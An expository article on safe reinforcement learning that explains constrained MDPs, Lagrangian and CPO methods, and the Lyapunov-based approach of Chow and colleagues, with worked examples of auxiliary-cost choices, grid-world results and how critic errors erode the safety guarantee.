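# Lyapunov functions and conservative safety critics in constrained reinforcement learning, and their limits in nonlinear control

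## Learning under a safety limit: the background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Its errors do little harm in a video game but much more on a factory floor. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must keep harm within some limit, ideally even while they are learning. Two families of methods aim for safety during learning. One uses the Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory, to turn a limit on total harm into a condition at each state. The other trains a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the probability of failure and uses it to reject actions. Both families use the same formal setting, and researchers compare them with the same two standard methods.

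### A robot that must not hit walls

Take a wheeled robot that is learning to cross a building to its charging dock. At each time step it reads its state $s$ (position, heading, speed, distance to the walls) and picks an action $a$ (a speed for each wheel), after which it lands in a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. The rule by which it picks is its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. In current work a neural network usually computes the policy, and learning means adjusting the network's weights $\theta$. The reward $R$ might be the number of metres of progress towards the dock. The robot's objective is a sum over the whole future:

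$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same expected sum for a robot that starts in state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected sum if it first takes action $a$ there and then follows its policy. The advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice in $s$. The robot doesn't know the true values, so it has to estimate them from experience using a critic, a learned function that is typically a second neural network.

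Nothing described so far stops the robot from hitting the walls. The obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every collision, but the results can depend heavily on the size of the penalty. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot accumulated very large safety penalties, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

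A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. The environment charges a constraint cost $C$, here 1 for each step in contact with a wall and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a cost budget $d$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d$$

Conventions vary between papers. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) minimises a task cost instead of maximising reward, sums constraint costs without a discount until the episode ends, and writes the budget as $d_0$. Linear programming solves the problem exactly when there are few states and the probabilities $P$ are known. A robot with a continuous range of positions and unknown wheel dynamics needs a different method.

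### Three kinds of limit, and when they apply

The CMDP constraint limits expected total cost. It is easily confused with a limit on the probability of failure, which keeps the chance of touching a wall at any point in the episode below some $\chi$, or with a state-wise constraint, which must hold at every state the robot visits. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) warn in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that many CMDP algorithms constrain expected cost without guaranteeing that any single run stays in the safe set.

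Expected cost and probability of failure can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose the budget is 5 contact steps per episode, undiscounted. The first policy avoids contact in nine episodes out of ten and scrapes along a wall for 40 steps in the tenth. Its expected cost is 4, so it satisfies the CMDP constraint, although it fails in 10% of its episodes and violates the state-wise constraint 40 times in each of them. The second policy touches the wall for exactly one step in every episode, so its expected cost is only 1 but its probability of failure is 100%.

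There is a one-way bridge between them. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the short proof that

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. A budget of 0.05 expected contact steps therefore keeps the failure probability at or below 5%. The price is caution. If every failure is a 40-step scrape, that budget allows only one failed episode in 800, where the 5% limit would have allowed 40. The inequality also needs an undiscounted sum: at $\gamma=0.99$ a collision at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total, so a discounted budget can look healthy while late crashes are common. The gap closes in one useful case. If the episode stops at the first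 collision, an episode can cost at most 1, and the undiscounted expected cost is exactly the probability of failure.

Averages hide bad episodes in real training runs as well. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that Constrained Policy Optimization, the second of the standard methods below, had a mean safety cost of 16.75 on Car Goal, a simulated driving task, but a 90% quantile of 53 and a 99% quantile of 73.

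A safety limit may have to hold during training, after deployment, or both. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should not crash while it explores during training and should also keep to its safety constraints once on the road. An algorithm that is safe at the end of training may have crashed thousands of times along the way, which is acceptable in a simulator. On hardware, every policy in the sequence $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ must stay within the budget, since the robot has to run each of them to collect the data for the next.

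### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method puts the penalty back into the objective and lets training set its weight. The policy maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, while the weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, moves after each update by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

with $\alpha$ a learning rate. The weight rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can handle the policy half; the combination with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used one, goes by the name PPO-Lagrangian. That ease goes some way to explain why, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate safe learning without a model of the environment.

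The weight adjusts late because it rises only after the cost has exceeded the budget. Suppose the robot discovers how to drive fast, and the weight needed to keep it off the walls jumps from 1 to 5. If the cost exceeds the budget by 40 per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.4 per update, so the robot stays over budget for about ten updates. The weight keeps rising until the cost is back at the budget. The penalty is then at its peak and makes the policy far too cautious, after which the cycle can start again.

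Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, made this precise. For the simpler problem of minimising $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)=0$, with both updates running continuously, the two rules combine into

$$\ddot{x}+A\dot{x}+\alpha\,g(x)\nabla g(x)=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g$$

which is the equation of an oscillator with damping $A$. In control terms the multiplier is an integral controller, one that reacts to the accumulated error and to nothing else. Known proofs that the method converges to a policy within the budget make the delay worse, because they assume that the weight learns more slowly than the policy does. Achiam and colleagues had watched the result in 2017: their four-legged robot stayed near the limit until it learned to run, at around update 350, and then its cost spiked. Starting with a very high weight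 (they tried 1,000 on simpler tasks) kept the agent safe but could cut its reward substantially.

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the weight's update, one proportional to the current violation and one that tracks how fast it is changing. This damped the swings in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. But *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between this version and the plain one on its own tasks, even after a good deal of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the weight, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the oscillation as even worse when a network learns a separate weight for each state. Tightening the cost limit also makes training harder. Safety Gym experiments had commonly allowed a cost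 of 25 per episode, and when *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the limit to zero, training became unstable and the Lagrangian baselines failed to reach a reasonable reward.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to remove the lag. At each update, CPO recalculates how far the policy can move without exceeding the budget, rather than carrying a weight over from the previous update.

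The difficulty is that nobody knows what a new policy will cost before running it. CPO estimates the cost from data that the current policy $\pi_k$ has already collected, and picks the new policy $\pi$ with the highest estimated reward subject to

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

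The left-hand inequality is the surrogate constraint. It adds the expected change in cost to the current policy's cost. The change is estimated with $A_C$, the advantage computed for constraint cost instead of reward, so a positive value marks an action more dangerous than the policy's average. The estimate has an error because it takes actions from the new policy but states from $d^{\pi_k}$, the distribution of states that the old policy visits. A robot that starts taking corners more tightly, for example, will reach states for which the old policy collected little data. The right-hand inequality, the trust region, limits this error by restricting how far the action probabilities may shift, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

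For a policy that solves this problem exactly, Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the worst case:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has at any state. The bound permits some violation at every update. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If the robot's cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.07. Shrinking the trust region helps only slowly, since cutting $\delta$ by a factor of 100 lowers the term by a factor of 10. The theorem explains why small steps are safer, but the number it gives is nearly useless to a safety engineer.

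The practical algorithm approximates further. A policy network has thousands of weights, so CPO replaces the surrogate constraint by its tangent at the current weights $\theta_k$:

$$c+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

where $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current overspend, $b$ the gradient of the cost, and $H$ the curvature of the divergence. This linearised problem is cheap to solve. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the surrogate constraint, and if no permitted step meets the linearised constraint, CPO forgets about reward for one update and moves purely to reduce cost. For a further margin the 2017 experiments added to the true cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

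In those experiments, on simulated point-mass, four-legged and humanoid robots, CPO held this padded cost close to its limit, while with a learned multiplier the cost swung above and below it. Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 study in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering several kinds of robot, Lagrangian methods were safer, while CPO and its relatives preserved reward at the expense of safety in high-dimensional tasks. Wachi and colleagues credit neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian with a safety guarantee, during training or after it. That seems accurate for the algorithms people run, as opposed to the idealised update in the theorem.

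Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the same view of both methods and offer a newer bound, which holds with high probability throughout training and also covers limits on the probability of failure. It requires more episodes per update as the number of policy weights grows. For 5,000 weights, gradient estimates bounded by 1, a sampling error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure at each update, their formula gives about 13 million episodes per update. They trained controllers that worked on a real humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that the implementation did not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

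### Lyapunov functions, and what "nonlinear" refers to

Control theorists use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system settles down without having to solve its equations of motion. The standard example is the energy of a pendulum with friction, which is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest, positive in every other state near rest, and never increases as it swings. In general, for a system $\dot{x}=f(x)$ with target state $x^*$, the function $V$ must satisfy $V(x^*)=0$, $V(x)>0$ elsewhere, and $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)\le 0$ along the motion. If $V$ strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, the system returns to the target when started close enough. If $V$ can stay constant away from the target, proving this requires an extra argument. The method is useful because an inequality checked one state at a time yields a conclusion about whole trajectories.

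Chow and colleagues also used a local condition to obtain a global guarantee, but for a different quantity. In a CMDP, the Lyapunov function is an upper bound on the remaining constraint cost. It starts within the budget, and at each step the current cost plus the function's expected next value is no greater than its present value. This condition does not require the system to settle or to reach a target state, so a robot that circles an open floor forever can satisfy it. A controller that brings the robot to rest against a wall can be stable in the control theorist's sense and still incur constraint cost at every step.

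In this setting, "nonlinear" can describe the dynamics or the constraint cost, and the two cause trouble at different points. The robot's sideways motion depends on the sine of its heading, so a model of the dynamics fitted around one heading is inaccurate at another. Many such systems are control-affine, with the form $\dot{x}=f(x)+g(x)u$. Here $\dot{x}$ can depend nonlinearly on the state $x$, but at any given instant it varies linearly with the action $u$. The constraint cost can also be a nonlinear function of the action. Suppose the action is a speed $v$ and the cost is the distance the robot needs to stop, which is $v^2/2$ at a braking rate of 1 m/s². The robot needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 m/s, and the tangent at that speed predicts 1.5 metres for 2 m/s. The true distance is 2 metres, so a robot that relied on the tangent to choose 2 m/s with 1.8 metres of clear floor would hit the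 wall.

CPO makes a different linear approximation, in the weights of the policy network, where the trust region keeps the step short. Neither kind of curvature matters when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. The expected cost of a choice is then a sum of table entries weighted by the action probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities even when the system's dynamics are nonlinear.

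## A Lyapunov function for problems with finitely many states

A cost budget limits the total over a whole episode, but an agent picks its actions one state at a time. The exact solution comes from one large linear programme (an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear) that sets the action probabilities for every state together. The time needed to solve it grows quickly as states are added. Chow and colleagues instead compute a ceiling for each state on the constraint cost still to come, then solve a small separate problem at each state to keep the policy under those ceilings.

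### The condition, and why it is enough

Let $C(s)$ be the constraint cost of one step in state $s$, and let $D_\pi(s)$ be the expected constraint cost from $s$ to the end of the episode under policy $\pi$. The method starts from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that is within the budget $d_0$, so $D_{\pi_B}(s_0)\le d_0$ at the starting state $s_0$. One candidate is the policy that minimises constraint cost and ignores the task. If that policy is over budget, the problem has no solution.

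A Lyapunov function relative to $\pi_B$ is any function $L$ that is never negative, equals zero once the episode has ended, satisfies $L(s_0)\le d_0$, and obeys

$$C(s)+\sum_a \pi_B(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,L(s')\;\le\;L(s)$$

at every state before the end. At least one such function always exists, because $D_{\pi_B}$ itself satisfies the inequality with equality.

Now take a different policy $\pi$ and put it in place of $\pi_B$ in the inequality, leaving $L$ as it is. If the inequality still holds at every state, $\pi$ is within the budget too. To see why, begin at the start:

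$$L(s_0)\;\ge\;C(s_0)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(s_1)]$$

The inequality also holds at $s_1$, so $L(s_1)$ is at least $C(s_1)$ plus the expected value of $L(s_2)$. Substituting that smaller quantity gives

$$L(s_0)\;\ge\;C(s_0)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(s_1)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(s_2)]$$

and after $n$ substitutions

$$L(s_0)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}C(s_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(s_n)]$$

The last term is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Since this is true for every $n$, the expected total cost $D_\pi(s_0)$ is at most $L(s_0)$, which is at most $d_0$.

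The condition at each state is linear in the action probabilities at that state and involves no others, so each state's problem is small and easy to solve. If $L$ and the transition probabilities are exact, $\pi$ can also differ from $\pi_B$ by any amount and still stay within $d_0$, whereas CPO's bound loosens as the policy step grows.

The same proof applies when the constraint limits the probability of failure, even if the episode continues after a failure. Chow and colleagues add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already been in a hazardous state, and they count the cost only on the first visit, so $d_0$ limits the probability of ever reaching a hazard. The flag doubles the size of the state space.

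### Spending the unused budget

The choice $L=D_{\pi_B}$ is safe but too conservative. If the baseline's expected cost is 0.1 and the budget is 0.3, then $L(s_0)=0.1$, and any policy that passes the test also has an expected cost of at most 0.1, so at least 0.2 of the budget goes unused.

To make use of it, the method pretends that the baseline pays a little extra at each state. This extra charge is the auxiliary cost $\epsilon(s)\ge 0$, and the Lyapunov function becomes the baseline's expected total of real and pretended costs:

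$$L_\epsilon(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(C(s_t)+\epsilon(s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s\Big]$$

The baseline now satisfies the condition at $s$ with exactly $\epsilon(s)$ to spare, and a new policy may use up that margin. Written out, the condition on the new policy is

$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a)\;\le\;\epsilon(s)$$

where $Q_L(s,a)$ is the value of $L_\epsilon$ when the agent first takes action $a$. The left-hand side measures how much more dangerous the new action probabilities are than the baseline's, and $\epsilon(s)$ is the most that the state can tolerate.

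The pretended charges have to fit inside the budget. If $N(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ in an episode under the baseline, the requirement $L_\epsilon(s_0)\le d_0$ becomes

$$\sum_s N(s)\,\epsilon(s)\;\le\;d_0-D_{\pi_B}(s_0)$$

The right-hand side is the slack, the part of the budget that the baseline leaves unused. Chow and colleagues reason that a larger auxiliary cost allows more policies, so they choose $\epsilon$ with a linear programme that maximises the unweighted sum $\sum_s\epsilon(s)$ under this constraint.

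That programme has a simple solution. A unit of $\epsilon$ adds the same amount to the objective wherever it goes, but it uses up $N(s)$ units of slack, so the best place for it is the state that the baseline visits least. All the slack goes there, and $\epsilon$ at that state equals the slack divided by its expected number of visits. (If the baseline never visits some state, the division is by zero and the programme has no finite solution.) Alternatively, one can require $\epsilon$ to be the same everywhere. The expected visits to all states add up to the expected length of the episode, $\mathbb{E}[T]$, so the largest constant is

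$$\epsilon=\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(s_0)}{\mathbb{E}[T\,|\,\pi_B]}$$

When the expected length takes a lot of computation to find, an upper bound $\bar T$ can replace it. This makes $\epsilon$ smaller and the method more conservative.

### An example with two routes

A small example shows how much the choice matters. From the start, the agent goes to a hazard with probability $p$ or to a harmless state with probability $1-p$, and then the episode ends. The hazard has a constraint cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so the expected constraint cost is $p$. The budget is 0.3 and the baseline policy has $p=0.1$. The hazardous route is quicker, so the best permitted policy has $p=0.3$.

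With a constant auxiliary cost, the slack is 0.2 and every episode has two steps, so $\epsilon=0.1$. The Lyapunov function is then 1.1 at the hazard, 0.1 at the harmless state, and $0.1+0.1\times1.1+0.9\times0.1=0.3$ at the start. A new policy passes the test at the start if

$$1.1\,p+0.1\,(1-p)\le 0.3$$

which means $p\le 0.2$. Taking $p=0.2$ as the next baseline leaves a slack of 0.1, so $\epsilon=0.05$ and the next policy can reach $p=0.25$. After that come 0.275 and 0.2875. The gap to 0.3 halves each time, because half the slack always goes to the second step, where the agent has no choice to make. After ten updates the gap is about 0.0002.

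The linear programme does much worse. The baseline makes 1 expected visit to the start, 0.9 to the harmless state and 0.1 to the hazard. The programme puts all the slack on the hazard because it has the fewest expected visits, which gives $\epsilon=0.2/0.1=2$ there. The Lyapunov function is now 3 at the hazard, 0 at the harmless state and 0.3 at the start, so the test is $3p\le0.3$, or $p\le0.1$. The agent can't raise $p$ above the baseline's 0.1, and since the next baseline is the same, $p$ stays at 0.1 forever.

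A third option is to put everything on the start state, the only one where the agent makes a decision. This permits $p=0.3$ in a single update.

| Where the slack goes | $\epsilon$ at start | $\epsilon$ at hazard | $\epsilon$ at harmless state | Sum of $\epsilon$ | Highest $p$ permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the hazard | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Equal everywhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
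| All on the start | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The linear programme's objective ranks the three options in exactly the wrong order. A larger auxiliary cost doesn't always admit more policies, although the objective is based on the idea that it does. Slack at a state loosens the test there, but it also raises $L$ at that state, which makes it look more dangerous from every state that leads to it. With $\epsilon=0.05$ at the start and zero elsewhere, the agent may go up to $p=0.15$. Adding $\epsilon=1$ at the hazard still fits the budget but lowers the limit to 0.125.

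### How close the baseline must be to the optimum

The option in the table's last row is an instance of a general result. Chow and colleagues prove that for any optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is an auxiliary cost that turns the optimal policy's own expected cost into a Lyapunov function for the baseline. It is

$$\epsilon(s)=\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,D_{\pi^*}(s')$$

In the example this gives $(0.3-0.1)\times1=0.2$ at the start and zero elsewhere. The paper's appendix subtracts the two policies in the opposite order, but this error is harmless because the later steps use only the size of the difference. One problem with the formula is that it contains $\pi^*$, the policy the method is meant to find. Another is that individual values of $\epsilon$ can be negative.

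They therefore replace it by an upper bound on its size, $\epsilon^*(s)=2\,\bar T\,C_{\max}\,D_{TV}(s)$. Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, and $D_{TV}(s)$ is the total variation distance between the optimal policy and the baseline at $s$, which is the amount of probability one would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. Assumption 1 of the paper requires this bound to be small at every state:

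$$\max_s\epsilon^*(s)\;\le\;\min\left\{\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(s_0)}{\bar T},\;\;C_{\max}\,\frac{\bar T C_{\max}-\bar D}{\bar T C_{\max}+\bar D}\right\}$$

where $\bar D$ is the highest expected total cost that any policy can run up from any state. When the assumption holds, the policies that pass the test with $\epsilon^*$ include an optimal one, and ordinary dynamic programming finds it.

That would be a strong result, because Bellman's principle fails under a budget. Without constraints, the principle lets one find the best policy by picking the best action at each state, given the values of the states that follow. With a budget, cost incurred in one state leaves less for the others. Restricting each state to actions that pass the Lyapunov test restores the principle, and Chow and colleagues believed theirs to be the first such result for CMDPs.

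But the assumption is very strict. In the two-route example, the episode length is 2 and the distance at the start is $0.3-p$, so the assumption requires $4(0.3-p)\le(0.3-p)/2$. Only $p=0.3$ satisfies this, which means the baseline must already be optimal. On the paper's test grid, with episodes of up to 200 steps and a budget of 5, the first term limits the distance to at most $5/(2\times200^2)$, or 1/16,000. If the baseline and the optimal policy are both deterministic, they would therefore have to choose the same action in every cell. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since the constant auxiliary cost approaches 0.3 from a baseline that violates it.

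There is also no practical way to check this condition, because measuring the distance to the optimal policy requires knowing the optimal policy. Chow and colleagues concede that verification is challenging, and a NeurIPS reviewer of their paper called the condition "not verifiable computationally".

Another reviewer objected to the assumption that every policy ends the episode within a fixed number of steps $\bar T$. If that holds for all policies, no state can recur within an episode, since an agent that can return to a state once could return to it any number of times. The grid experiments seem to violate this, as an agent can step left and then right. The safety proof above still holds, because it needs only a finite, non-negative $L$. Adding a clock to the state would satisfy the assumption, but it would increase the test grid's 625 states to 125,000. A discount factor also removes the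 need for a fixed end, and *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) formulates the method that way.

### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Since nobody can compute the ideal auxiliary cost in advance, the algorithms approach it by repetition. Safe policy iteration starts with a policy $\pi_0$ that is within the budget and repeats three steps:

1. Treat the current policy $\pi_k$ as the baseline, compute its slack, choose $\epsilon$ and build the Lyapunov function.
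2. Compute the expected task cost of $\pi_k$ from every state.
3. At each state, choose the action probabilities with the lowest expected task cost among those that pass the Lyapunov test. The result is $\pi_{k+1}$.

The last step is a linear programme with one variable per action. Without the Lyapunov test, its solution would be a single best action. The test adds one inequality, so the solution may have to mix two actions, but never more than two. In the example, this means the agent takes the hazardous route some of the time.

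Chow and colleagues use the argument above to prove that if $\pi_k$ is within the budget, then so is $\pi_{k+1}$. The expected task cost never rises, because $\pi_k$ passes its own test and is always available as a fallback. The policies converge if small extra terms break ties between equally good solutions. Chow and colleagues do not claim that the resulting policy is optimal, and it need not be. The version of the two-route example that never leaves $p=0.1$ satisfies all three guarantees but is not optimal.

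Safe value iteration alternates between the steps more often. It keeps an estimate of each action's task cost, updates the estimate using one step of lookahead restricted to actions that pass the test, and immediately rebuilds the Lyapunov function around the resulting policy. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm stays within the budget and converges, but they do not prove that each policy is at least as good as the last.

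Both algorithms replace one large linear programme with many small ones. On a 60-by-60 grid with four moves, the exact method solves a programme with 14,400 variables. Each iteration of the safe algorithms solves 3,600 programmes with four variables each, which took about 25 seconds in the reported test. Safe policy iteration needed 60 iterations, or roughly 1,500 seconds of policy optimisation, and safe value iteration needed 200, or roughly 5,000 seconds. The exact method took more than 9,500 seconds but returned the true optimum. The reviewer who had questioned Assumption 1 still thought the algorithms required a lot of computation for a grid world.

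### Replacing the tables with networks

When there are too many states to list, or the transition probabilities are unknown, neural networks must replace the tables. The paper gives two algorithms that use them. Safe DQN corresponds to value iteration and adapts the deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action from a store of past transitions. Safe DPI is an approximate form of policy iteration.

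Each trains three critics on stored transitions. $\hat Q$ estimates the remaining task cost, $\hat Q_D$ the remaining constraint cost, and $\hat Q_T$ the number of steps left in the episode. The last two are enough to build the Lyapunov function with a constant auxiliary cost:

$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{d_0-\sum_a\pi_k(a|s_0)\,\hat Q_D(s_0,a)}{\sum_a\pi_k(a|s_0)\,\hat Q_T(s_0,a)},\qquad \hat Q_L(s,a)=\hat Q_D(s,a)+\hat\epsilon\,\hat Q_T(s,a)$$

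The numerator is the estimated slack and the denominator is the estimated episode length. The deep algorithms therefore never solve the linear programme for $\epsilon$, which is probably better, judging by the two-route example.

The update then solves the small per-state problem for a batch of sampled states. This gives good action probabilities only for those states, so policy distillation trains a policy network to reproduce them by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The trained network generalises to states outside the batch. Solving the per-state problem doesn't require a known model of the dynamics, contrary to what the reviewer who worried about the running time concluded, because it uses only $\hat Q$ and $\hat Q_L$, which the critics learn from samples.

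With many actions the exact per-state solution becomes slow, and Chow and colleagues replace it with a smoothed one that has a closed form:

$$\pi'(a|s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\hat Q(s,a)+\lambda(s)\,\hat Q_L(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

A small $\tau$ brings this close to the exact answer. The weight $\lambda(s)$ plays the same role as the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, but each state has its own. A binary search recomputes the weight at each update instead of adjusting its previous value, so it does not lag. With continuous actions, the sums over actions become integrals. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addresses that case.

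In safe DQN, $\hat Q$ estimates the cost of following the best permitted actions from the next state on, while in safe DPI it estimates the cost of following the current policy. Safe DPI can also take partial steps, $\pi_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)\pi_k+\alpha\pi'$, to keep learning stable. These steps preserve the guarantee because the Lyapunov condition is linear, so any mixture of two policies that satisfy the condition also satisfies it.

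### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues ran all their experiments on one kind of task. An agent starts in the corner of a 25 by 25 grid and must reach a goal placed at random along the opposite edge. It receives a reward of −1 for each move and 1,000 for reaching the goal. With probability 0.05, a move takes it to a random neighbouring cell instead. Obstacles cover 30% of the grid in the standard setting, and the agent can pass through them at a constraint cost of 1 each time. The standard budget for this cost is 5. The results are averages over 20 trials.

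The first set of experiments gave the algorithms the true transition probabilities and varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50%. Every method began with the policy that minimises constraint cost. The comparison included the exact linear programme, the Lagrangian method and two older ways of simplifying the constraint, the step-wise and super-martingale surrogates, each in a policy-iteration and a value-iteration version. The step-wise surrogate divides the budget evenly over the longest possible episode. The super-martingale surrogate uses the larger of the budget and the remaining constraint cost at each state.

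Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also stayed within the budget and was close to optimal when obstacles were few, but numerical instability reduced its performance as obstacles increased. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget on crowded grids. All four surrogate versions were safe but hardly improved on the policy they started with.

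The step-wise surrogate is weak because it divides the limit of 5 evenly over 200 steps. This allows an expected cost of only 0.025 per step, which rules out almost any deliberate move onto an obstacle, even though the shortest routes across the grid take only 24 to 48 moves. The constant auxiliary cost divides the slack by the expected length of an episode rather than the maximum, so the allowance per step is much larger when the baseline policy takes a fairly direct route. Beating this surrogate is therefore modest evidence for the Lyapunov method, and the comparison with the Lagrangian method on crowded grids is stronger evidence.

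In the second set, the algorithms learned without a model, from either the agent's encoded coordinates or a picture of the whole map, with budgets of 1 and 5. Training ran for about 20,000 episodes. Safe DQN and safe DPI solved the tasks, sometimes with returns close to those of their unconstrained versions. The Lagrangian versions often earned less and were more likely to break the constraint during training, even with a multiplier chosen by extensive search. A learned multiplier did about as badly or worse.

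To make the task harder, these runs started from a randomised policy rather than one known to be within the budget. The theory does not cover this case. If the baseline is over budget, the slack is negative and so is $\hat\epsilon$, and the test then requires every state to be safer than before by a fixed margin, which may be impossible in some states. Chow and colleagues observed that once an algorithm had found a safe policy, all its later policies stayed safe. This is encouraging, but it does not account for the unsafe episodes before that point.

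Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, later compared the method with their own algorithm on a smaller, 12 by 12 grid, with a budget of 20 and 20 random seeds. Their algorithm kept to the constraint better but earned somewhat less return. At every state, it estimates the cost the agent has probably incurred so far, adds the expected cost still to come, and requires the total to stay within $d_0$. It doesn't need a Lyapunov function, and the survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) presents it as an answer to the heavy computation of earlier methods.

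The saving weakens the guarantee. The safety theorem of Satija and colleagues holds only if no state's action probabilities change by more than $(d_0-D_{\pi_k}(s_0))/(2C_{\max}T^2)$ in one update. The same expression limits the baseline's distance from the optimum in Assumption 1, and with 200 steps and a slack of 5 it is again one part in 16,000. An algorithm can enforce a limit on its own updates, which it can't do for its distance from an unknown optimum. But learning would be extremely slow at that pace, and the Lyapunov method stays safe without such a limit.

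### What function approximation takes away

For the deep algorithms Chow and colleagues offer no theorem. They say that safe DPI shares the properties of safe policy iteration, including safety during training, if the errors in the value and policy networks are low. How low can be worked out from the proof. Suppose the Lyapunov condition fails by at most $\eta$ at each state. Each substitution then adds an error of up to $\eta$, and the final bound is

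$$D_\pi(s_0)\;\le\;d_0+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$$

An error of 0.01 per step looks harmless, but over 200 steps it adds 2 to a budget of 5.

Errors can also build up from one update to the next. In the two-route example, suppose the critic estimates the hazard's cost as 0.5 when it is really 1. The baseline's estimated cost is then 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the estimated slack is 0.25 and $\hat\epsilon$ is 0.125. The test becomes $0.5p+0.125\le0.3$, which permits $p=0.35$, so a single update takes the agent from well within the budget to over it. The next update permits 0.475, and the sequence approaches 0.6, twice the budget, while the estimated cost never exceeds 0.3. If the critic instead overestimates the hazard's cost as 2, the agent settles at $p=0.15$ and uses only half its budget.

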